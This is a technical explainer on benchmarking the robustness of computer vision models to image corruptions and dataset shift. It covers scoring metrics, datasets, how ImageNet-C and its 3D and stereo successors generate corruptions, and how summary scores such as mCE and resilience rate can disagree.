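# Robustness of vision models to image corruptions and dataset shift: classification, segmentation, depth and optical flow

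## What do these models predict, and what can change in their input?

Computer vision models predict from images which objects are present, where they are, how far away they are and how they move. Researchers mostly develop and test these models on clean images, meaning photographs or renderings that nobody has degraded, and mostly take the test images from the same source as the training images. A model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when images are degraded or come from a different source. Both changes are common. For example, a car's camera has to work in fog and darkness, its video may be heavily compressed, and the car will eventually drive through a city unlike any in the model's training data.

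Given a photograph from such a camera showing a road, parked cars, a cyclist and some sky, an image classifier gives one label for the whole picture, perhaps "minivan". A segmentation model gives each pixel a class, such as road or cyclist. A monocular depth model uses this one image to estimate the distance from the camera to the surface shown at each pixel. An optical flow model also needs a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and gives each pixel a motion vector. For example, the vector might show that a point on the cyclist's helmet moved 12 pixels to the right and 1 pixel down. Segmentation, depth and flow are dense prediction tasks because the output has a value at every pixel. Stereo matching, which is closely related to optical flow, is also a dense prediction task and compares two simultaneous images from cameras mounted side by side.

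### Scoring labels

The standard test for classification comes from a yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each image has one label even if it shows several objects, so a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. The contest therefore let a model name five classes and counted an error only if none of them matched the label (top-5 error). Top-1 error, a stricter measure often used in work on robustness, is the share of images on which the model's most confident label differs from the true one. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, had a top-1 error of 23.9% on clean images, or about 11,950 wrong answers on ImageNet's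 50,000 validation images.

Classification of clean images looked nearly solved years ago by top-5 error, the looser measure. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, the classification contest's final year, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

Segmentation needs a score that a model cannot inflate by labelling everything "road". Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, use intersection over union, which for each class is

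$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP those it gives to the class wrongly, and FN those it misses, all over the whole test set. Suppose 100 pixels truly show cyclists, and the model marks 90 pixels as cyclist, 80 of them correctly. Then IoU is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or 0.73. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this over the classes. If the only other class were road, with an IoU of 0.95, mIoU would be 0.84. A rare class weighs as much as a common one in that average. Within a class, though, big objects dominate, and Cordts and colleagues point out that this bias matters in street scenes, where one nearby bus covers more pixels than many distant ones.

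### Scoring distance and motion

*RoboDepth*, a test suite by Kong, Xie and colleagues for depth models on degraded images, uses two main measures. AbsRel is the absolute error divided by the true depth, averaged over pixels, and lower is better. δ1 is the share of pixels whose predicted and true depths differ by a factor below 1.25, and higher is better. If three pixels lie at 10, 20 and 40 metres and the model predicts 11, 26 and 38, the relative errors are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05, so AbsRel is 0.15. The ratios of larger to smaller depth are 1.10, 1.30 and 1.05, so two of the three pixels pass and δ1 is 0.67.

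Both measures penalize errors in overall scale, which are hard to avoid when the input is a single image. A photograph of a room and a photograph of a perfect dollhouse can be identical. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, estimated how much of their model's error comes from this ambiguity. They replaced the average log depth of each prediction with the true average and left the relative layout unchanged. The error in log depth fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of it came from getting the overall scale wrong. A model that puts everything at exactly twice its true distance has an AbsRel of 1 and a δ1 of 0, although it gets the shape of the scene exactly right. Comparisons of depth models across datasets therefore depend a good deal on whether the testers correct for scale first.

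A second camera removes the ambiguity. Place two parallel cameras a distance B apart (the baseline), each with focal length f measured in pixels. A point at depth Z and sideways position X lands at horizontal position fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two positions is the disparity d, and it equals fB/Z. Turned round, this gives

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

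Near objects have large disparities and the sky has a disparity of zero. KITTI, a driving dataset, has a baseline of 54 cm. If the focal length is 700 pixels, a disparity of 37.8 pixels means a depth of 10 metres, and 7.56 pixels means 50 metres. Underestimating each disparity by one pixel changes these depths to about 10.3 and 57.6 metres. The same disparity error therefore causes a much larger depth error for distant objects.

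The usual score for optical flow is end-point error (EPE), the mean distance in pixels between two flow fields, normally the predicted and the true one. If the true motion of a pixel is (30, 40) and the model predicts (33, 44), the prediction is off by 3 pixels across and 4 down, so its end-point error is 5. The KITTI benchmark also reports an outlier rate, the share of pixels whose error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true displacement. The pixel above is an outlier because its true motion is 50 pixels long, which makes the error 10%. If the true motion were 200 pixels, the same error would be only 2.5%, and the pixel would not count as an outlier.

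Average error and the share of errors above a threshold can rank models in opposite orders. In *Spring*, Mehl, Schmalfuss and colleagues tested two older flow networks, PWC-Net and SPyNet, on a new high-resolution benchmark. PWC-Net was off by more than one pixel on 82% of pixels, and SPyNet on 30%. Yet PWC-Net had the better average end-point error, 2.29 against 4.16, because its many mistakes were small and SPyNet's fewer mistakes were large. A claim that one flow model is "more robust" than another can therefore depend on which measure is used. The same is true of the summary scores built on these measures (mean corruption error, mean resilience rate, the stability score and effective robustness).

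### The clean datasets

Eight datasets supply most of the clean images and true answers in this field.

- ImageNet, in its contest version: web photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000 for validation.
- Cityscapes: street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German, with 5,000 finely labelled images and 19 scored classes.
- ADE20K: about 25,000 everyday scenes with a label on every pixel and 150 classes in the benchmark, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, describe.
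- KITTI: stereo video from a car, with distances from a laser scanner; Menze and Geiger (2015), in *KITTI 2015*, added 200 training and 200 test scenes with moving objects.
- NYU Depth V2: video of 464 indoor scenes from a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that records depth along with colour.
- FlyingThings3D: about 25,000 rendered stereo frames of everyday objects flying along random paths.
- Sintel: 1,064 training frames from an open-source animated film, with exact optical flow.
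- Spring: 6,000 stereo pairs in full HD from another open-source animated film, with exact flow and disparity.

The last three are computer-generated because no instrument directly measures the motion of every pixel in a real street. *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow* (Mayer, Ilg and colleagues, 2015), which introduced FlyingThings3D, describes how KITTI's makers worked around this. They combined laser scans with the car's own motion, which works only at scattered points on static parts of the scene, and later fitted 3D car models to cover moving vehicles approximately. This limited precision is also why KITTI's outlier rule allows errors of up to 3 pixels. Rendered scenes have exact answers at every pixel, but they look less like the real world.

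### Corruption and dataset shift

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody has chosen to fool a particular model. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trace such changes to their physical causes: light, weather, temperature and camera motion affect the optics and electronics of a camera, and imperfect lenses add blur of their own. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a set of corruptions C,

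$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\,\right]$$

where x is a clean image, c(x) its corrupted version, f the model and y the true label. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change that someone tailors to make a given model fail, so adversarial robustness describes a worst case and corruption robustness an average.

Corrupting an image usually leaves the label y in the formula unchanged. A cyclist in fog is still a cyclist, and the road is still the same distance away. Testers can therefore corrupt the images in an existing dataset by program, keep the labels, and attribute any loss of accuracy to the corruption alone. Some corruptions do require changing the labels. For example, when Kamann and Rother warped images to imitate lens distortion, they had to warp the label maps in the same way.

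Dataset shift is a difference between training and test data in scenes, cameras, motion, lighting or labels, and usually several of these change at once. KITTI and Cityscapes both show streets from a moving car, but Cordts and colleagues counted an average of 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image in Cityscapes, against 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI, whose suburban roads are quieter. Lighting alone can also matter. Even within Cityscapes, which was carefully balanced, their segmentation network scored 3.8 points higher on test images from the end of the year than on the full test set. They suspected that the soft light of cloudy autumn days was the reason, so they sorted the images by outside temperature. The network did 4.5 points better on cold days and 0.9 points worse on warm ones, which fits their guess, though temperature is only a rough proxy for cloud cover.

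Labels can also shift, though less visibly. When ADE20K's only annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. In one image, the annotator labelled the same region "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Two datasets with different annotators and class lists can disagree about a pixel even in an ordinary image. Stereo datasets can also differ in how they label the sky. Mehl and colleagues note that they often allow only positive disparities, while Spring gives the sky its correct value of zero. RAFT-Stereo, a strong stereo network they tested without training it on Spring, was off by more than one pixel on 97% of sky pixels and 10% of the rest. The difference in sky labels probably explains much of that failure.

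Data from the same source as a model's training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. The same foggy image can therefore be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow when recording Cityscapes, so an image of a snowstorm is very different from the training data of a model trained only on that dataset. Sintel contains fog and motion blur, so a model trained on it has already been trained on both. Kong and colleagues count corrupted images as out-of-distribution, which is reasonable for models trained on clean data.

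Zero-shot evaluation means testing a model on a dataset from which it saw no training images. For their first comparison on Spring, Mehl and colleagues used flow models that their developers had trained on Sintel, without adapting them. Such a test is harder the more the two datasets differ. Sintel and Spring both come from animated films, so good zero-shot results on Spring are weaker evidence of performance on real streets than the term might suggest.

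### Why the same disturbance does different damage

The same blur over the street photograph affects the four kinds of model differently. A classifier can combine evidence from the whole image. In the contest images, the object fills 35.8% of the picture, averaged over the classes, so a vehicle's wheels, windows and outline all help identify it, and the classifier can still be right if some of them disappear. Blur is more likely to cause errors when classes look alike. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and a blur that leaves an animal recognizable as a dog may erase the coat texture that distinguishes two terrier breeds.

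Segmentation has no such reserve near the edges of objects, where each pixel falls on one side or the other. If a model finds a pedestrian 10 pixels wide but places the whole figure 2 pixels too far left, the overlap is 8 pixels wide and the union 12, so IoU is 0.67. The same error on a bus 200 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.98 (198/202). Noise can do more harm than shifted edges because it can make the model misclassify whole regions. One of Kamann and Rother's strongest networks fell from 78.6% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images to 60.9% under defocus blur and 14.9% under Gaussian noise, even though they left the two heaviest noise levels out of the average. The harm from blur depends heavily on its type, as the same network still reached 76.4% under a blur that they modelled on real lenses.

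Monocular depth models rely on learned cues. Eigen and colleagues list line angles and perspective, object size and position in the image, and atmospheric effects, and they argue that a model needs a view of the whole scene to relate these cues. Distant hills look pale and hazy, so a model may learn that haze means distance and could then overestimate how far away a nearby car is in fog. Blur that hides where a wheel touches the road removes another cue. Errors can also affect the whole image, since a wrong estimate of the scene's scale shifts the predicted depth of every pixel in the same direction.

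Flow and stereo models don't need to recognise objects, but they have to find the same point in two images. Mayer and colleagues built one version of their stereo network around this step. The network first turns each image separately into a map of features, then compares every position in one map with positions along the same row of the other, over a range that corresponds to 160 pixels in the original images. Optical flow needs a two-dimensional search because a point can move in any direction. Matching therefore depends less on how bad each image looks than on whether both have changed in the same way. Darkening both frames uniformly may leave most matches intact. Independent noise in each frame makes true matches look less alike, and blur makes false ones look more alike, especially on plain surfaces such as asphalt. Frost on the lens stays still while the street moves behind it, so a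 model that matches the frost perfectly will estimate no motion.

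## How are corrupted test images made in 2D and 3D?

Programs generate most corrupted test images, because waiting for bad weather is slow and yields no clean version of the same image for comparison. A few lines of code therefore determine what counts as fog or blur in the test.

The best-known suite is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 corruptions in four families.

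- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a scatter of extreme pixel values that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur from a camera rushing towards an object.
- Weather: snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
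- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching and squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich randomly varied the corruptions within a severity where they could, so each foggy image has a different fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

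Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. Kong and colleagues later applied similar corruptions to depth estimation in KITTI-C and NYUDepth2-C.

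### One operation from each family

The Python library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, and most of its operations are simple. In the examples below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the settings are for full-size images.

For Gaussian noise, the program adds a separate random number from a normal distribution to each colour value of each pixel, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, where about 19% of the values in a mid-grey area (0.5) are clipped to 0 or 1.

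Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disk around it. The disk's radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5, so the number of pixels averaged grows from about 29 to about 317. In an image 224 pixels wide, the largest disk spans nearly a tenth of the width.

Fog starts with a cloud pattern P, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The program generates it with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid from coarse to fine by averaging neighbouring points and adding a random amount each time. It then adds the pattern to the image and rescales the sum:

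$$I' = (I + cP)\,\frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here I is the clean pixel, m is the brightest value in the clean image, and c rises from 1.5 to 3 with severity. The formula has no term for distance, so if m is 1, the contrast between two pixels under equally thick cloud falls to 40% of its original value at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, however far away the objects they show are.

To apply JPEG compression, the program saves the image at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7 out of 100, then reloads it.

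### What 2D corruptions get wrong

Real fog hides a distant building more than a nearby car, but the formula above treats them alike. Uniform defocus is unrealistic for a similar reason, since a real lens that is out of focus at one distance is in focus at another. Motion blur should also depend on distance, but the ImageNet-C version smears near and far points by the same amount. If a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels moves 2 cm sideways during an exposure, a point 1 metre away smears over 14 pixels and a point 10 metres away over 1.4 pixels.

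The fog in ImageNet-C varies randomly in thickness and carries no information about distance. This may matter little for classifying an image of one large object, but it matters more for a monocular depth model that relies on haze to estimate distance.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the scene's geometry. They fall into eight families that need different amounts of 3D information.

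| Family | Corruptions | Needed besides the image |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of field | near focus, far focus | depth map |
| Camera motion | blur from motion across the view, blur from motion along it | depth map |
| Lighting | flash, shadow, several light sources | 3D mesh |
| Video | two kinds of H.265 compression, transmission errors | depth map |
| Weather | fog | depth map |
| View changes | field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | 3D mesh |
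| Semantics | occlusion of an object, scale of an object | 3D mesh with labelled objects |
| Noise | low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantization | nothing |

A depth map gives the distance to each surface visible to the camera. A mesh is a model of all the scene's surfaces, including hidden ones. The program needs the mesh to cast shadows from a lamp outside the picture, or to move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge. The noise family isn't 3D, but Kar and colleagues included its three effects because ImageNet-C lacks them.

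For refocusing, the program cuts the image into layers by depth and keeps either the nearest or farthest region sharp. It blurs every other layer according to its distance from that region, then blends the layers together. A batch of 128 small images takes 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform blur. This is fast enough to generate images during training as well.

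To create camera-motion blur, the program turns each pixel into a point in 3D space, moves a virtual camera along a short path and renders a view at each stop. These views include areas that near objects hid in the original photograph, so an inpainting method fills them with plausible content. Combining the views blurs near objects more than distant ones. The video corruptions use the same method to make a short clip from a single photograph. The program then compresses or damages the clip as a video and keeps one frame.

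### The fog equation

For fog, Kar and colleagues use a standard optical model. With I for the clean pixel value and z for its depth, the foggy value is

$$I' = I\,e^{-\beta z} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta z})$$

The first term is the light from the object that reaches the camera through the fog. The second is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera. A is the brightness of the fog and β is its thickness.

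Suppose β is 0.03 per metre, A is 0.8 and the pixel belongs to a dark car with I = 0.2. At 10 metres, e^(−0.3) = 0.74 of the car's light gets through the fog, so the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26, about 0.36. At 50 metres, only 0.22 of the light gets through and the pixel becomes about 0.67, close to the fog's 0.8.

Contrast between two surfaces at the same depth shrinks by the same factor, to 74% at 10 metres and 22% at 50. ImageNet-C's mildest fog leaves about 40% regardless of depth, so it hides a cyclist at 10 metres more than this 3D fog does, and a cyclist at 50 metres less. One weakness of the 3D fog is that it uses a single β for the whole scene, which makes it perfectly even, while ImageNet-C's fog is patchy.

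### Using predicted depth

Kar and colleagues first applied the corruptions to 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scans with full geometry. ImageNet has no depth maps, so for ImageNet and COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, they predicted depth with the monocular depth model MiDaS and then added refocusing and fog in the same way.

Depth enters the fog equation only through the product βz, so the tester can correct a uniform scaling error in the predicted depth by changing β. For example, if the model places everything at twice its true distance, halving β gives the correct fog. But if the predicted depth is wrong for only one object, that object gets the wrong amount of fog, and no single β gives the correct fog for the whole image.

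To measure the effect of using predicted depth, Kar and colleagues generated 1,280 corrupted images from Replica, a set of indoor scenes with true depth, using both the true depth and MiDaS's predictions. The same model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This is good enough for comparing averages, but it leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, so the model's error can be rather different on the two versions of an individual image.

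They also compared their refocused images with 200 images made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program that often needs manual work. The model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than the correlation between After Effects and uniform 2D blur. This supports using their method in place of After Effects. Both sets are synthetic, though, so the comparison gives little evidence about photographs from a real lens.

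### Corrupting video and stereo pairs

A corruption applied to a single image only needs to look plausible in that image. For flow and stereo models, it also matters whether the corruption is plausible across both images of a pair. Running the ImageNet-C code on each frame of a video would produce a new frost pattern in every frame, whereas frost on a real lens changes slowly.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) adapts 20 corruptions to Spring's test frames, producing 20,000 corrupted stereo pairs. The corruptions include three colour changes (brightness, contrast, saturation), five blurs (defocus, Gaussian, glass, motion, zoom), four kinds of noise (Gaussian, impulse, speckle, shot), three kinds of quality loss (pixelation, JPEG, elastic transformation) and five weather effects (spatter, frost, snow, rain, fog).

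Consistency in time means that an effect changes smoothly from frame to frame. For example, frost stays on the lens. Consistency between the cameras means that an effect, such as a change in brightness, is the same type and strength in both views. Frost deliberately differs between the views, because two lenses don't freeze in the same pattern. Consistency in depth applies to fog, rain and snow, which Oei and colleagues place in the 3D scene before projecting them into each view. Of the 20 corruptions, 16 have at least one kind of consistency. The other four are types of noise, which the program generates separately for each image, much as a real sensor would.

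ImageNet-C makes snow by smearing a flat layer of random specks in one direction and adding it to the image. RobustSpring models each snowflake or raindrop as a particle moving through 3D space over many frames. It projects each particle into the left and right cameras at every step, so the particle's disparity matches its distance. The particles are partly transparent, and their colour depends on the scene's lighting. Rain alters about 90% of the pixels and snow about 60%, because rain streaks are longer.

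All this requires the depth of the scene and the position of the camera, which the makers of Spring keep secret for the test frames. Using the true values would have given the answers away. Anyone with both the clean and the foggy image could solve the fog equation for depth:

$$z = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{A - I'}{A - I}$$

For the dark car above, with I' at 0.3555 before rounding, the fraction is 0.74 and the equation gives a depth of 10 metres. Stereo disparity can be calculated from depth, so people could have used a published set of foggy images to work out the correct disparities.

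Oei and colleagues therefore estimated the geometry from the images. A matching network called MS-RAFT+ supplied the disparities, which they converted to depth, and a program called COLMAP reconstructed the camera's path. On Spring frames with public ground truth, the disparities were off by 1.09 pixels on average, and 5.6% of pixels were outliers. They could check the camera paths only by judging whether the snow and rain moved realistically. MS-RAFT+ is also one of the flow models they test, so its errors affected the fog, rain and snow in the images it was tested on. It is unclear whether this helps or hurts its results.

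To add motion blur, the program averages the colours along each pixel's estimated motion between frames, so fast-moving parts of the scene blur more than slow ones.

### How strong is severity 3?

The severity levels in ImageNet-C are hand-picked settings for each corruption, and the same level can differ in strength between datasets. In YAMLE's copy of the code, the strongest Gaussian noise for 32 × 32 pixel images has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is weaker than severity 2 for full-size images (0.12). Two of the extra corruptions also change in kind as severity increases. Saturation reduces colour at severities 1 and 2 but increases it from 3 upwards, and spatter switches from water to mud at severity 4.

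A later suite needs some way to match its strengths to those of ImageNet-C, and a common choice is structural similarity (SSIM). It compares a clean patch x with the corrupted patch y:

$$SSIM(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all patches, and it equals 1 when the two images are identical.

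For corruptions that ImageNet-C also has, such as motion blur, Kar and colleagues set each of the five severity levels to match the average SSIM of the same level in ImageNet-C. For the others, they kept SSIM in a similar range. View changes and occlusion have no such levels because the corrupted image shows a different view, so comparing it with the original patch by patch would mean little. For these, they smoothly varied the camera angle or how much of the object was hidden.

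RobustSpring has only one severity per corruption because running a single scene flow (3D motion) model on all 20 corruptions already produces 2.1 terabytes of raw output. Its results therefore can't show whether a model gets worse gradually as fog thickens or performs well up to a point and then fails abruptly. Oei and colleagues tuned each corruption to an SSIM of about 0.7, except for noise, which they tuned to about 0.2.

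The exception is needed because of how SSIM reacts to noise. Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115. Adding it to a patch of plain wall with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowers SSIM to about 0.11, with the usual constants, while adding it to a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers SSIM only to about 0.86. Noisy images with large plain surfaces therefore get very low scores even when a viewer can easily make out the scene. Blurring a plain wall changes almost nothing, so SSIM stays high. A threshold of 0.7 for every corruption would have allowed only faint noise.

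To check the thresholds against human judgement, Oei and colleagues showed people a clean frame with three corrupted versions, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and asked which looked "reasonably" corrupted. Across 140 comparisons, people picked the level used in RobustSpring 87% of the time. The study was small and covered five of the 20 corruptions. For noise, the chosen level was the strongest offered, so the study could not test whether people would have accepted more noise.

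Corruptions with equal SSIM aren't necessarily equally difficult for a model either. SSIM measures how much the picture has changed, and a model may depend on details that one corruption removes and another leaves alone. Comparing a model's performance in rain and under blur at the same SSIM is fairer than comparing it at arbitrary settings, but it still assumes that SSIM is a sensible measure of strength for both.

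### Which corruptions make the list?

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes* (2019) criticises ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. Noise and blur make up 7 of the 15 corruptions, so a method that helps only against them can still raise the average considerably. Kar and colleagues add occlusion and camera rotation, but their only weather effect is fog, and they acknowledge that they didn't balance the families of corruptions. RobustSpring includes rain and snow but leaves out glare, dust, and moving or coloured lights. Adding such lights would require rendering the scene again.

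Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the ImageNet-C average counts all 15 equally, so frosted glass matters as much as a change in daylight. Equal weights are plainly wrong for a car in Madrid, and weights that suit Madrid would be wrong for a car in Tromsø.

Adding corruptions broadens a test only if they cause different failures. Kar and colleagues measured how much failures overlap by correlating a model's errors on different corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.32 among the 2D corruptions, 0.28 among the 3D ones and 0.30 between the two groups. They take the lower figure as a sign that their 3D suite is more diverse, but the gap is small. The better argument for the 3D suite is that its images look more like what a camera would record.

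### Do the labels still fit?

Classification labels stay correct even after elastic transformation, at least while the object is recognizable. At high severities it may no longer be, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

Unlike classification, dense prediction needs corrupted images that still line up with their per-pixel labels. Zoom blur at severity 5 disrupts this alignment by averaging the image with copies magnified by up to 1.3 times. A point 80 pixels from the centre is smeared outwards as far as 104 pixels, and its average position is 91. Segmentation tests that reuse ImageNet-C's zoom blur with the original label map therefore score the model against outlines that are about 11 pixels too far in at that point. Noise and JPEG compression avoid this problem because they leave everything in place.

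If a corruption shifts parts of the image in a known way, testers can shift the labels to match, as Kamann and Rother did for lens distortion. A 3D mesh makes this possible for changes of viewpoint, because testers can use it to render a new depth map along with the new image. Correct labels are harder to define for rain and snow. If a raindrop falls in front of a parked car, the correct optical flow at that pixel could be the motion of the drop or of the car, depending on the use. A driver-assistance system should ignore the rain, while a film editor may want to track it.

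Oei and colleagues score robustness by comparing a model's prediction on the corrupted images with its own prediction on the clean ones, without using the true flow. A model that tracks every raindrop correctly therefore gets a worse score than one that ignores the rain, so Oei and colleagues report each corruption separately and let users skip those that don't suit their purpose.

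## How is robustness measured?

A classifier tested on ImageNet-C gets 75 error rates, one for each combination of corruption and severity, and a depth model tested on KITTI-C gets 90 scores. Researchers summarize these in one or two numbers, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the formula they use.

### Error compared with a baseline

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With E for the top-1 error at severity s under corruption c, the corruption error (CE) and its mean are

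$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c$$

AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by construction, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruptions unequal weights. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which range from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Getting one more image in a hundred right therefore lowers a model's corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. These weights depend only on AlexNet's errors, not on how much each corruption matters in practice.

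Changing the baseline can reverse a comparison, so an mCE means little unless the baseline is named. Suppose model P has errors of 0.1 and 0.4 on two corruptions, and model Q has 0.2 on both. With P as the baseline, Q's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so Q has an mCE of 125% and looks worse than P. With Q as the baseline, P's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so P has an mCE of 125% and looks worse than Q.

A low mCE can come from high accuracy on clean images alone. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, therefore also defines a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

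$$Relative\ CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{clean})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} - E^{AlexNet}_{clean})}$$

AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to 88.6% under Gaussian noise, an increase of 45.1 points. A newer network whose error rate rises from 24% to 70%, an increase of 46 points, has a corruption error of 79% (70/88.6) but a relative corruption error of 102% (46/45.1). Its error rate under noise is lower than AlexNet's, but noise raises it by slightly more.

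### How much performance survives?

Kong and colleagues adapted mCE to depth estimation. They first combined the two usual depth scores into one depth estimation error (DEE):

$$DEE = \frac{AbsRel - \delta_1 + 1}{2}$$

DEE is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a model that doubles every distance. It can exceed 1 for a very bad model because AbsRel has no upper limit.

Their mCE has the same form as the one for ImageNet-C, with DEE in place of the top-1 error. The baseline is the depth model MonoDepth2 on KITTI-C and another, AdaBins, on NYUDepth2-C. They also report a resilience rate (RR), which is the share of its clean performance that a model keeps. For corruption i with L severity levels,

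$$RR_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} (1 - DEE_{i,l})}{L\,(1 - DEE_{clean})}$$

and the mean resilience rate (mRR) averages this over the corruptions. Higher is better.

The two scores can disagree completely. Take one corruption at one severity, on which the baseline's error is 0.25.

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Resilience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% | 0.80 / 0.95 = 84% |
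| Model B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.25 = 160% | 0.60 / 0.62 = 97% |

Model B loses less of its performance on the corrupted images, but it performed worse to begin with, and its error on those images is still twice that of model A. Model A is therefore the better choice for estimating depth in fog.

Real models can also have a high mRR and large errors. On NYUDepth2-C, the depth model SimIPU without pretraining has an mRR of 92.52%, compared with 85.83% for AdaBins, but its mCE is 200.17%, compared with 100% for AdaBins. The published averages imply clean errors of about 0.37 for SimIPU and 0.11 for AdaBins, whose average error on corrupted images is 0.238. SimIPU is therefore worse on clean images than AdaBins is on corrupted ones, so mRR is only useful alongside an error score.

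The unequal weights of mCE also matter here. One version of a third model, DepthFormer, has an average DEE of 0.237 on the corrupted images, slightly better than AdaBins, yet its mCE is 106.34%. It does better than AdaBins on noise and compression, where AdaBins has large errors, and worse in altered lighting, where AdaBins has small ones. A small difference in mCE between two models may come almost entirely from this weighting.

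### Stability instead of accuracy

All the scores above need true answers. Oei and colleagues instead measure how far a flow or stereo model's prediction moves when the image changes. They start from the Lipschitz ratio

$$L^c = \frac{\lVert f(I) - f(I^c) \rVert}{\lVert I - I^c \rVert}$$

where I is the clean image, I^c its corrupted version and f the model. The ratio is the change in the output per unit of change in the input. (A Lipschitz constant in the strict sense is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs, whereas this is the ratio for one pair.) They had already tuned their corruptions to look about equally strong, with a lower SSIM target for noise than for the rest, so they dropped the denominator and kept the distance between the two predictions. When end-point error is the distance, the stability score is

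$$R_{EPE} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega} \lVert f_i(I) - f_i(I^c) \rVert$$

where Ω is the set of pixels. A score of 3 means that the corruption moves the predicted flow vectors by 3 pixels on average. They also report the share of pixels whose prediction moves by more than 1 pixel, and KITTI's outlier rate with the clean prediction in place of the truth.

Leaving out the denominator, the size of the change in pixel values, is harmless when comparing models on one corruption, because every model gets the same images. It matters more when comparing corruptions. The brightness change adds 0.39 to every pixel value, while the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115. The flow network RAFT scores 0.92 under the brightness change and 7.43 under the noise, 8 times as much. Dividing by the size of the change would raise that ratio to about 27, ignoring clipping. Corruptions can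 be matched by how strong they look to a viewer or by how much they change pixel values, and neither standard is obviously right.

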